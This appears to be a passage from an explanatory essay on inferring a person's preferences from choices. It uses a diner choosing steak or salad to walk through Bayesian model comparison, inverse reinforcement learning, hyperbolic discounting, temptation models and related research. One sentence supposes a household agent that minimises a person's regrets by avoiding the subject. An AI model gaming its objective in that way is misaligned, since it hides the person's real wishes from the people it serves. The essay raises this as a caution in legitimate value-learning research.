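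A fairer comparison averages the likelihood over all the values a model allowed before anyone saw the data. Suppose each difference in either model can be −2, 0 or 2, with equal prior probability. Model A's average over its three values is 0.0014. Model B's average over its nine combinations is 0.049. Most of these combinations fit badly, and some are implausible, such as preferring salad when hungry and steak when full. Model B's average is still higher, but by a factor of 35 instead of 93.

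This averaging can also favour the simpler model. If the person had eaten two steaks and two salads after each kind of lunch, it would favour Model A by a factor of about 1.7.

#### The day of the week

A context unrelated to appetite can also score well. Suppose the eight evenings ran from one Monday to the next, and a third model has a separate difference for each day of the week. Six of the days occur only once, so the model can fit those six dinners whatever they were. It can't fit both Mondays, because the person ordered steak on the first and salad on the second. With a difference of 2 in favor of the dish ordered on each of the other days and zero on Mondays, the record's probability is about 0.12, or 30 times Model A's best.

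Averaging over the candidates removes that advantage. For a day that occurs once, the average likelihood is exactly one half whichever dish the person ordered, because the candidates that predict steak balance those that predict salad. The average for the whole record is 0.0024, below both the 0.049 for lunch and the 0.0039 for tossing a coin every evening.

Averaging does not protect an observer who tries many contexts and reports only the best. If someone checks a hundred irrelevant yes-or-no columns, each as random as a coin, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one separates the steaks from the salads perfectly and so scores as well as lunch. An honest observer would spread the prior probability over all hundred columns, which more than cancels a factor of 35. Lunch remains a credible explanation only because it deserves a larger prior than the other columns, since we already know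 that lunch affects appetite.

Another dinner would also help distinguish the lunch model from the day-of-the-week model. Suppose the person has a light lunch on the following Tuesday. The lunch model, averaged over its remaining candidates, gives steak a probability of 84 per cent. The day-of-the-week model gives it 31 per cent, because the person ordered salad the previous Tuesday. If the person orders steak, the odds in favour of the lunch model increase by another factor of nearly three.

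### The dishes the diner turned down

With more than two dishes, logistic choice becomes

P(dish) = e^u(dish) / sum of e^u over every dish on the menu

The rejected dishes appear in the denominator, so the same order can be strong or weak evidence depending on what else was available. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If hers was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie.

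They also work through a small numerical case, restated here with dinners. Each dish has a utility of 1 or 2, with a prior probability of 0.4 that it is 2. If the kitchen has only steak, ordering it leaves the probability that its utility is 2 at 0.4. Ordering steak over salad raises that probability to 0.51, and ordering it over both salad and soup raises it to 0.56. All three orders would be identical in a log that records only the dish the person ate.

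To test whether people reason this way about each other, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. For about half the students, each card showed one or more bags of candy and the bag someone had chosen, which always contained candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. The other students saw sets of electric shocks instead and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. The researchers compared the average rankings with those of a Bayesian model that used logistic choice. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

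The strongest evidence of a preference for X in the candy set came from a person who gave up a bag of four other candies to get a single X. Choosing a four-candy bag that included X over a bag with one candy was much weaker evidence, since almost anyone would do the same. The students' ranking of the cards also depended on both halves of Bayes's rule. A model that used only the probability of the choice for someone who liked X best had a correlation of −0.51 with their rankings. It ranked choices with only one bag available highest, because a person who loves X is certain to take that bag, even though everyone else is too. A model that used only how surprising the choice was, averaged over all possible tastes, had a correlation of 0.74.

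The researchers then built a rival without a choice model. It scored each card on up to ten features, such as the number of candies taken and the number of bags rejected, with weights fitted to the students' own rankings. On candy cards left out of the fitting, its average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.98 for the Bayesian model, which had no fitted numbers. This is the day-of-the-week problem again, because ten weights can fit chance patterns in 37 cards. A version that penalised large weights did better, with 0.85 for candy and 0.88 for shocks. The Bayesian model's 0.90 for shocks is only slightly higher, so the evidence that people invert a choice model is much clearer for pleasant options than for unpleasant ones.

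A second experiment, with 160 people online, repeated a 1974 study by the psychologist Darren Newtson and added two new comparisons. In one case, Lee takes a bag with X and one other candy, and rejects two bags of two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and rejects two bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more candies, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but may have wanted the other candy in the bag. Newtson's rules of thumb conflicted here, so they didn't predict who would seem to like X more. The Bayesian model predicted that people would judge Rachel to like X slightly more, and they did.

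The third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If they do, seeing someone make the same choice several times should add nothing to seeing it once. Thirty people judged eight pairs of choices, and in every pair their average judgement fitted the model in which people sometimes fail to choose their best option. In the dinner example, seeing the diner choose steak once after a light lunch raises the probability that they prefer steak when hungry from 0.33 to 0.59, and seeing it four times raises it to 0.91.

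These experiments show that people's intuitions resemble the Bayesian calculation, but not that the intuitions are accurate, because the people choosing the candy were imaginary and had no real tastes to check against. The model's simplifications also matter more at dinner than with candy. The model adds up the utilities of the items in a bag, but ice cream and tomatoes are worse together than either alone. It also counts a rejected duplicate as new evidence, so its estimate of how much someone likes steak is higher if they order it over two nearly identical salads than over one.

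### When the kitchen had run out of steak

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

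A shortage of steak could remove all the evidence that lunch matters. Suppose the kitchen had run out of steak on the four evenings when the person ate salad. Each salad would then have had a probability of 1, whatever the person wanted. A constant preference for steak, with d at 2 every evening, would give the record a probability of 0.881⁴, or about 0.60, higher than Model B's 0.36. If we average over the candidates as before, the two models tie exactly, because the person never had a choice after a heavy lunch. An agent that did not know about the shortage would still favour the lunch explanation by 35 to 1, and might keep ordering salad after heavy lunches for someone who would have preferred steak every time.

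Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from such mistakes in simulations. A robot had to cross a 20-by-20 grid containing lava to reach a goal worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred their rewards from it while assuming a different set of available routes. The researchers then compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the true set. For every type of mistake they tried, the median loss was zero, so the robot usually did just as well despite its error.

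When both sets included the best route, the average loss or gain was at most 0.04. The steak shortage is an example of a worse type of mistake, in which the assumed menu adds an option better than any the person actually had. In simulations of this type, the robot lost 0.23 on average and 1.6 in the worst case.

In the worst type, the robot made that mistake and also did not know about some of the options the person had. The average loss was 2.06 and the largest was almost 25. Suppose the diner can choose only salad or liver, and hates liver, but the agent thinks the menu is salad, fish and steak. The diner orders salad, and the agent concludes that they like it more than fish or steak, when they actually like it less. If the assumed menu had also included liver, the agent would at least have learned correctly that the diner prefers salad to liver.

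Freedman and her co-authors suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, because that makes the worst type of mistake less likely. This is sensible if the person's options are hard to find out, but it can also lead an agent to include steak that the kitchen doesn't have. A household agent can often do better by saving the menu from when the person ordered. It is harder to know which dishes the person noticed, especially on an app, where they may not have scrolled to the bottom. The simulations mostly drew the available routes at random, so they show how bad each type of mistake can be but not how often it happens.

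### Learning when a feature matters

Model B has one number for hungry evenings and one for full evenings, and both concern steak and salad. It gives the agent no help with soup. An agent could predict more if it described dishes by their features and learned how hunger changes the importance of each. An earlier example put adjustable weights on energy and freshness. With filling in place of energy, and hunger as its multiplier, the value of a dish is

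value = hunger × filling + freshness

where steak again scores 3 and 0, and salad 1 and 2. If hunger is 2 after a light lunch and 0 after a heavy one, steak is 2 ahead and then 2 behind, as in Model B. But the formula also covers a soup that scores 2 for filling and 1 for freshness, and it predicts that the diner will choose soup over salad when hungry and over steak when full.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) base a method for teaching robots on this idea. Their example is a kitchen robot that should keep its distance from a hot stove but may pass freely over a cold one. The person values safety over speed in both cases, and the heat only changes how much the robot's distance from the stove matters. They call a feature that accounts for this a *calibrated feature*.

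The robot learns in two stages. It first shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person may answer that the two are the same, as they would be if the stove were off in both. The robot learns from these answers how each feature should count in each context. It then asks which of two situations the person prefers overall, and learns the fixed weights that trade the features off against each other.

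The separate questions are needed because choices alone reveal only the product of the weight on filling and the hunger number in the dinner formula. Doubling the weight and halving every hunger number would leave all the predictions unchanged. If another person in the household cares less about filling food but gets hungry in the same way, an agent that has learned hunger's effect separately needs to change only the weight.

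Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot arm that carried blocks, cups and sharp utensils around a table. Compared with methods that learned the effect of context only from overall preferences, it needed a tenth as many preference questions to learn an equally accurate reward. With only five or ten such questions, it was up to 15 per cent more accurate. These counts exclude the first stage, where each method used 100 questions, or 300 in the harder tests. The largest gains came from tests where context affected only one feature and the researchers told their own method which one. The gains were smaller when context affected all three features.

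Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about hot stoves and sharp utensils. They rated the calibrated features above the plain ones after as few as 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Six of the twelve wanted broadly the same thing when the robot carried something sharp near a person, and the other six described five different patterns. This suggests an agent could start from a typical diner's response to hunger but would have to adjust it for each person.

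The method works only if the state includes the context, such as the stove's heat, so it cannot help an agent that has no information about hunger. Even with the heat available, the learned features sometimes still varied with distance when the stove was off, because the randomly chosen questions had not covered that situation well enough. A household agent would similarly need questions about evenings when hunger should make no difference.

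Other researchers have tried to do without a named context. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) keeps the features fixed and infers weights that change over time, using simulations and recordings of mice. Applied to dinner, this might show that the weight on filling food rose on some evenings, even if nobody recorded lunch, but the agent would still need a way to predict tonight's weight. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers a reward machine, including its memory, without observing the rewards or the nodes. This method could in principle identify "steak yesterday" as relevant without anyone specifying it. But it assumes the observer knows how the person would act after any sequence of events, and several different machines may fit that behavior.

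### Prices, budgets and values

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices for decades, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that they and machine-learning researchers derived the same logistic formula in different ways. In theory, someone who plans perfectly should take a single best action in each state. Economists explain why real choices vary by assuming that the person sees part of the state that the observer does not, as when a diner knows how hungry they are. In machine learning, one way to derive the formula is to give the agent a bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring.

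Economists mostly want to use the result to predict how people would respond to something new, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on cars, while machine-learning researchers want to use it to train an agent. The survey's largest machine-learning example used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A household agent would have only a few hundred dinners a year from one customer, so it could not rely on data alone to rule out bad explanations of that customer's choices.

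#### PEARL

*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) presents PEARL, an algorithm that combines inverse reinforcement learning with an older test from revealed preference theory. PEARL is designed for data on shoppers who divide a budget among goods at known prices. It first checks whether one utility function could explain all the purchases. They fail the check if, for example, a shopper buys one basket when a second is affordable, and later buys the second when the first is cheaper. When the purchases fail, PEARL shrinks the recorded quantities just enough to remove the contradiction.

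PEARL then starts with a candidate utility function and calculates, for each purchase, the cheapest basket with the same utility. Suppose steak costs $20 and salad $10, and someone spends $100 a week on two steaks and six salads. One candidate function is √(steaks × salads). Under that function, about 2.4 steaks and 4.9 salads would be just as good and would cost $98. If the person spends their money well, the function must be slightly wrong, because it implies that they wasted $2. PEARL adjusts the function to reduce this implied waste. Here the waste falls to zero when the utility is steaks^0.4 × salads^0.6, where the exponent 0.4 matches the 40 per cent of the budget spent on steak.

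PEARL predicted purchases almost perfectly for simulated shoppers who never made mistakes. With two goods and 160 purchases, a version that used a neural network as the utility function had a typical error of 0.009 units, compared with 1.98 for the best of seven standard prediction methods. When Grześkiewicz added random errors to the purchases, the typical errors were 0.24 and 1.86. When the shoppers' tastes shifted along with prices, they were 2.20 and 3.23, so PEARL's error was only about a third lower.

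The household agent has to deal with shifting tastes, which Grześkiewicz names as a key limitation of PEARL because its predictions always follow the person's earlier preferences. PEARL would not detect a problem in the eight dinners. Because steak and salad cost the same, the test treats the switching between them as a tie. PEARL could then fit the record with a function that values the two dishes equally, as Model A did. PEARL also assumes that more food is always better, which is reasonable for a week's groceries but not for someone who has just finished a large lunch.

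#### Learning what a person values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much each person cares about it. It assumes that everyone in a group agrees on the meaning. The algorithm first learns a reward function for each value from comparisons of how well two courses of action serve it, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from each person's behavior how much weight they give each value.

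In one example, a driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, a weighted total of −5.6. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2, a weighted total of −5.4, so the driver takes it. An observer who saw only that choice might think the driver cared more about sustainability, although the opposite is true.

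The method worked well in a simulated fire, where firefighters weighed professional caution against saving as many people as possible. It recovered their weights to within about 0.002, and the learned functions predicted their preferences between random courses of action more than 99 per cent of the time. But the test was easy in one respect, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the algorithm each firefighter's complete policy instead of a sample of actions. The algorithm also had 10,000 comparisons to learn the meaning of each value from.

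In a simulation of drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, the inferred weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads tended to save fuel as well as time, so a driver who wanted only to arrive quickly chose much the same routes as one who also cared about fuel. The household agent has the same trouble distinguishing a diner who cares about health from one who just feels full, at least until the choices include a light but unhealthy dish.

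## Telling a preference from a mistake

Model B is the best explanation of the eight dinners so far. In it, the diner values steak 2 more than salad after a light lunch and 2 less after a heavy one. Model C is another explanation, in which the diner values salad 2 more than steak every evening, but hunger adds 4 to the pull of steak when they order. After a light lunch, the diner usually orders steak, even though salad would have been better by their own standards.

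Logistic choice depends only on how far ahead one dish is when the person orders, so the two models predict exactly the same orders:

| Lunch | Steak's lead when ordering (both models) | Probability of steak | Steak's real advantage in B | Steak's real advantage in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | +2 | 0.88 | +2 | −2 |
| Heavy | −2 | 0.12 | −2 | −2 |

The eight dinners have a probability of 0.36 under both models. Each further dinner would multiply both probabilities by the same number, so an observer who starts out thinking the models equally likely will still think so, however many dinners they see.

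The agent should act differently under the two models. If there is steak in the house after a light lunch, the person eats it with probability 0.88. Under Model B, having steak there is worth 0.88 × 2, or about 1.76 an evening, so the agent should serve it. Under Model C, the value is about −1.76 an evening, so the agent should keep steak out of the house. If the agent considers the models equally likely, its expected gain from either action is zero.

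### Any reward can fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It models a person as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, so every planner and reward function that together produce the person's policy fit the evidence perfectly. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state, as the proof assumes.

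Even then, the reward could be anything. The proof is a planner that ignores its reward function and always orders steak after a light lunch and salad after a heavy one. It produces the diner's behaviour even if the reward function values only liver.

If we ignore noise and suppose the diner always follows the pattern, all of these pairs fit:

| Reward | Planner | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
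| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows the pattern | Someone who cares about nothing and eats by habit |
| 1 for the dish the person orders, 0 for the other | Takes the highest reward | Someone who never makes a mistake |
| −1 for the dish the person orders, 0 for the other | Takes the lowest reward | Someone who picks the worse dinner every time |
| 2 more for salad | Adds 4 to steak when hungry, then takes the higher total | The diner in Model C |
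| 2 more for steak | Reverses the reward, then does the same as in Model C | Someone who wants steak and tries to avoid it |

The last row shows how to reverse any explanation. If the sign of the reward is changed and the planner changes it back, the behaviour stays the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Doubling every reward doesn't change the person's choices, but this ambiguity is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes also stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. More environments don't help to tell a preference from a mistake, because a suitable planner can match whatever the person does there.

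Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose each dish could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst outcome is to serve a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. An agent can limit its average loss to 1 by tossing a coin every evening to choose the dish, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

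### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to produce the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The explanations in which the person cares about nothing, never errs, or always errs each add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the simplest available.

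A sensible explanation contains more information, because it implies how far each action falls short of the best immediate reward. For a person who never errs, the shortfall is zero in every state. For the diner in Model C, it is 2 after a light lunch and 0 after a heavy one. For a whole human life, the shortfalls would form a long, irregular list produced by blunders, biases and sacrifices made for later benefit, and encoding that list makes the program longer.

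This part of the argument is weaker than the proof that any reward can fit, because it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and call these results semi-formal. They also assume that no short program can compute the list of shortfalls from the policy. That assumption is plausible for a whole person but false for the diner, whose complete list is "2 after a light lunch". The reversed explanation doesn't need this assumption, because reversing adds only a couple of minus signs. Simplicity therefore cannot separate Model C from its opposite in any language where a minus sign is short.

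Another possible reply is that people's apparent biases make good use of limited thinking time, or did in the environment where humans evolved. If so, an observer could treat the planner as rational and infer the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people want roughly what would maximize their evolutionary fitness, which they don't.

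The most convincing reply is that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which parts of behaviour express what a person values and which are mistakes. Their example is a contestant in a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, says "I'm such an idiot" and blushes. Nearly everyone would infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. But the swearing and blushing are also behaviour, and a suitable planner could produce them from any reward. They are evidence of a mistake only if the observer assumes that embarrassment usually follows failure.

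Given such an assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because the simpler hypothesis is that all embarrassment means much the same thing. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the agent should treat embarrassment as evidence, not as something to minimise. For example, a household agent that tried to minimise regrets about dinner might do so by avoiding the subject altogether.

The earlier calculations contained a normative assumption. Logistic choice treats any consistent influence towards a dish as value and only random variation as error. An observer who uses it in its usual form never considers Model C, so Model B's success against the other candidates doesn't show whether the diner's hunger is a reason to eat steak.

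### Donuts on the way to the café

Observers can make some progress by specifying which mistakes to look for. Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's utilities from the person's routes through a small grid of streets with places to eat. The model infers two kinds of error at the same time, false beliefs and inconsistent discounting.

One model of inconsistency is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k at 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow by 100 to 55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days by 3.44 to 3.23, so a person who plans to wait for the larger sum will change their mind on day 30 and take the $100. The fixed discount factor γ never causes such reversals, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay.

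In their main example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but it runs past a donut store and she ends up eating there. This route is a poor one even if she wanted donuts, since another branch of the store was closer to where she started. Alice is a *naive* planner, who assumes her future self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is a *sophisticated* planner, who correctly predicts that she would give in at the donut store, so she takes a longer route around it and reaches the café.

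From Alice's route, the model infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut store. The model can also infer a preference for the option someone chose less often. When someone went to the donut store twice and took the long way to the café once, it gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version without inconsistent discounting inferred that they preferred donuts.

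Evans and his co-authors compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier routes that suggested a liking for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In another, 71 people saw a route without any history and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation, with explanations such as that Alice did not know about the nearer branch, or that Beth was heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

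A third experiment showed 50 people the three routes with two visits to the donut store. Of them, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to half to show that people recognise the donut visits as mistakes, but it suggests that they don't simply count visits.

Agreement between the model and human judges doesn't prove that either is right, because Alice and Beth are invented, and the researchers want a better standard than human judgement. Their model also makes the normative assumption that a person's real preferences are the undiscounted ones. Someone who thought people know best what they want when they can smell the donuts would call Alice's original plan the mistake.

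### Choosing next week's snack

Hunger also affects plans, so an agent can't fully avoid the problem by taking orders well in advance. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam, without telling them it was an experiment. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts.

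Some people chose a snack just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers also varied whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. This gave four groups of 50 people: hungry both times, full both times, hungry then full, and full then hungry. When the researchers returned with the snacks a week later, they let everyone choose again.

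When people ordered snacks for the following week, those who were hungry chose more unhealthy ones than those who were full, although their current hunger would have passed by then. Their orders also depended on how hungry they would be the following week, so they made some allowance for how they would feel. When the snacks were in front of them, they chose far more unhealthy ones than they had ordered.

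Read and van Leeuwen explain the change of mind with a form of discounting that gives extra weight to immediate benefits. In their illustration, restated here with snacks, fruit gives 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while chocolate gives 100 at once and 100 later. Suppose people halve every benefit that is not immediate. For a snack right now, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so they take the chocolate. For a snack next week, they halve all the benefits, so fruit is worth half of 225, or 112.5, and chocolate half of 200, or 100, and they order the fruit.

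The effect of current hunger is a greater problem for the household agent, because it can make a Model B diner look like a Model C diner. Suppose Model B is true, but when the person predicts a future appetite, 60 per cent of the prediction comes from the present one. After a heavy lunch, they plan dinner for an evening when they will be hungry. They expect steak's advantage to be

0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4

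and order salad. When the evening comes they want steak, and they are right to want it. An agent that trusted the advance order would conclude that the person values salad and has a weakness for steak. Advance orders are more informative if the person is equally hungry when ordering and when eating, as in two of Read and van Leeuwen's groups, because a change of mind then needs some other explanation.

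### Salad beside a grilling steak

In Model C, hunger leads the diner to the wrong dish but doesn't change what either dish is worth. A temptation might also make the alternative worse. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, observe that a salad may be less attractive within sight and smell of a grilling steak. Suppose that, to a hungry diner, a salad is worth 3 when there is no steak around and 1 beside a steak, and the steak is worth 2. Once the steak is there, the diner is right to order it, but they would have been happier if they had never entered the restaurant. An agent should keep steak away from this diner even though the diner never ordered the wrong dish. Unlike the frogs' legs in the earlier restaurant story, the steak affects the diner without giving them any information.

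Samuelson and Swinkels ask why evolution would produce such a creature. They answer that evolution cannot give an animal accurate beliefs about everything, so it corrects the animal's poor judgements by attaching pleasure to certain actions. An early human could judge fairly well whether a hunt was too dangerous, because the signs were visible, but would have been worse at judging whether it was safe to skip a meal, since famine might follow many years of plenty. Making steak more enjoyable would stop people from skipping meals but also send them on reckless hunts, whereas making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten encourages them to eat it without making the hunt more attractive.

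In one of their examples, surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1, and the best design adds 1/8 for taking an option such as food and subtracts 1/4 for passing it up when it is in plain sight. The total incentive to eat is then 3/8 when the food is in sight and 1/8 when the person would have to go and get it.

This theory explains how temptation could have evolved, but doesn't show that it did evolve that way. It also doesn't establish whether the agent should treat temptation as a preference or a mistake. A strong pull towards visible steak may have been useful to people at risk of famine, but a diner with a full freezer doesn't need to prepare for famine.

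#### What orders can't reveal about menus

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, describes a dieter who hides Oreos at the back of a cabinet and occasionally eats them. A robot that took each lapse as evidence of what the dieter wanted might try to help by moving the Oreos to the kitchen table.

Milli uses a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses a dish from it. Each dish has a *commitment utility* c, which is its value when nothing else is available, and a *temptation utility* t. At the table, the person takes the dish with the highest c + t. In advance, the person values a menu at

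U(menu) = highest c + t on the menu − highest t on the menu

The subtraction represents the cost of temptation, including the effort of resisting it.

Model C fits this form. On a hungry evening, c is 2 for salad and 0 for steak, while t is 0 for salad and 4 for steak. A menu with both dishes is worth 4 − 4 = 0, because the person eats the steak. A menu with only salad is worth 2, so the person would prefer to have no steak in the house. If t for steak were only 1, the person would eat salad from the menu with both dishes, but that menu would still be worth only 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who resists steak every night may therefore still prefer not to have it in the house, and an agent that observed only the dinners would find no evidence of that preference.

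The orders depend only on the sum of c and t, and an observer can divide that sum in any way. Milli proves that for any record of orders, some other set of preferences produces the same orders but ranks the dishes by c in exactly the opposite way. In the example, the sums are 4 for steak and 2 for salad. They could equally come from a person with a c of 2 for steak and 1 for salad, and a t of 2 for steak and 1 for salad. This person also orders steak, but values a menu with only steak at 2 and one with only salad at 1. (The construction in Milli's printed proof has a sign error that keeps the original ranking, but changing the sign fixes it.)

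Asking the person to compare menus solves the problem within the model. Two comparisons are enough for each pair of dishes:

| How the person ranks the menus | What they eat when both are there | The dish they value more |
|---|---|---|
| Both dishes and steak only are equally good, and better than salad only | Steak | Steak |
| Both dishes and steak only are equally good, and worse than salad only | Steak | Salad |
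| Salad only is best, then both dishes, then steak only | Salad | Salad, although steak tempts them |

The agent doesn't need to ask about every menu, because a menu's value depends only on the dish the person would eat from it and the dish that tempts them most. With ten dishes, the 1,023 possible menus have at most 55 different values, and Milli gives an efficient method for sorting them.

The method assumes that people can foresee their own temptations and don't feel them when comparing menus. Beth could answer the questions usefully, but Alice would see no reason to avoid a street with a donut store, so her answers would suggest that donuts don't tempt her. Milli's analysis is theoretical and does not test how many people are like Beth.

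### Evidence that could separate the models

Models B and C make different predictions about what the person will want in the house. Suppose the person does the shopping before knowing whether lunch will be light or heavy, and thinks the two equally likely. If we count the less valued dish as 0 and ignore noise, the choices have these average values:

| In the house | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
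| Steak and salad | 2 | 1 |
| Steak only | 1 | 0 |
| Salad only | 1 | 2 |

A Model B diner buys both steak and salad, as in the economists' work on flexibility. A Model C diner who foresees the problem buys only salad, even if the steak is free. Refusing free steak is fairly strong evidence for Model C because few people refuse free food without a reason, although the reason could be a full freezer or a vegetarian guest. The normative assumption is that the person's choice when shopping should count for more than their choice when hungry at dinner. Someone could reasonably reject this assumption and say that the shopper is being too strict.

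The agent could also listen for regret. Suppose the observer thinks that a Model C diner will express regret after 60 per cent of steaks, and a Model B diner after 20 per cent. Each expression of regret then triples the odds in favour of Model C, and each steak without one halves them. After three regrets in four dinners, those odds are 13.5 times what they were. But the 60 and 20 per cent figures express the normative assumption as numbers. An observer who thinks people regret good dinners as often as bad ones would use the same figure for both models, such as 40 per cent, and regret would then give no evidence about which model is right.

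Regret expressed right after a large steak may reflect only fullness. It is much better evidence of a mistake if the person expresses it the next evening, when they are hungry again.

Asking the person to reflect when full has the same weakness. Both models predict that a full person prefers salad, and Read and van Leeuwen's results suggest that this preference will affect what the person says about hungrier evenings. Treating the full person's answer as final also assumes that appetite should not count as a reason to eat something, which is roughly what the two models disagree about. The agent could instead ask at both times. If the person says while hungry, with the steak on order, "I wish I didn't want this," the observer can favour Model C without ranking fullness above hunger, but still has to assume that people usually mean such remarks.

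### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Every choice model is wrong to some extent. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how much these errors affect the inferred reward. If a mostly accurate choice model always led to a mostly accurate reward, researchers could improve their models gradually and expect better results. But the problem might be impossible to overcome in practice if a slight error in the model could cause a large error in the reward.

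A small error in modelling a diner's choices can do great damage if the diner has a nut allergy. Suppose a dish without nuts is worth 100 more to the diner than the same dish with nuts, but the diner sometimes misreads the menu and orders the dish with nuts 1 per cent of the time. A logistic choice model has no separate term for misreading, so fitting it to these orders gives a utility difference of only about 4.6. The fitted model would predict the diner's orders almost perfectly. But suppose an agent relying on it could get the diner a dish worth 2 more by risking contact with nuts. The agent should accept a risk of at most 2 per cent, but it would accept up to 43 per cent.

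Improving a model's predictions doesn't always improve its inferences. Milli proves this with a small example, restated here with diners. An observer believes that steak lovers and salad lovers are equally common. The steak lovers order two steaks and one soup, and the salad lovers order four salads and two soups. In one choice model, everyone orders their favourite two-thirds of the time and soup otherwise. A rival model treats steak lovers the same way, but has salad lovers ordering soup two-thirds of the time.

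The rival is worse at predicting orders, giving the nine orders a quarter of the probability that the better predictor does. But it is better at inferring tastes. When someone orders soup, the rival gives two-to-one odds that they are a salad lover, which matches the data, while the better predictor gives even odds. The rival does well because its mistake happens to cancel the observer's mistaken belief that half of these orders came from salad lovers, when two-thirds did. Designers therefore can't judge what an agent has learned about someone's tastes only by how well it predicts their next order.

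The two main ways to improve the choice models are to add known features of human behaviour by hand, as Evans and colleagues did with hyperbolic discounting, and to learn the choice model from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and others tried the second approach in 2019 and found significant practical difficulties. They also cite a more encouraging study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong choice models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. That gives designers a reason to include known biases even when they can't include all of them. The finding doesn't help with Models B and C, because the observer can't tell from the orders which is more accurate.

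### Values and errors in language models

Researchers now apply the same kind of inference to language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in three games where two players' interests partly conflict. In one, a player can give up tokens to benefit both players overall. The researchers estimated two things together: how much weight each model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment, and how much it was affected by several sources of error, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move, and random lapses.

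The models also answered one-off questions of the sort economists use to measure people's preferences. In their answers, all three gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave them almost none. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because the difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. An observer has to decide which choices show what the models value, or whether the two settings call for different values, just as with a diner who orders salad in advance and steak at the table.

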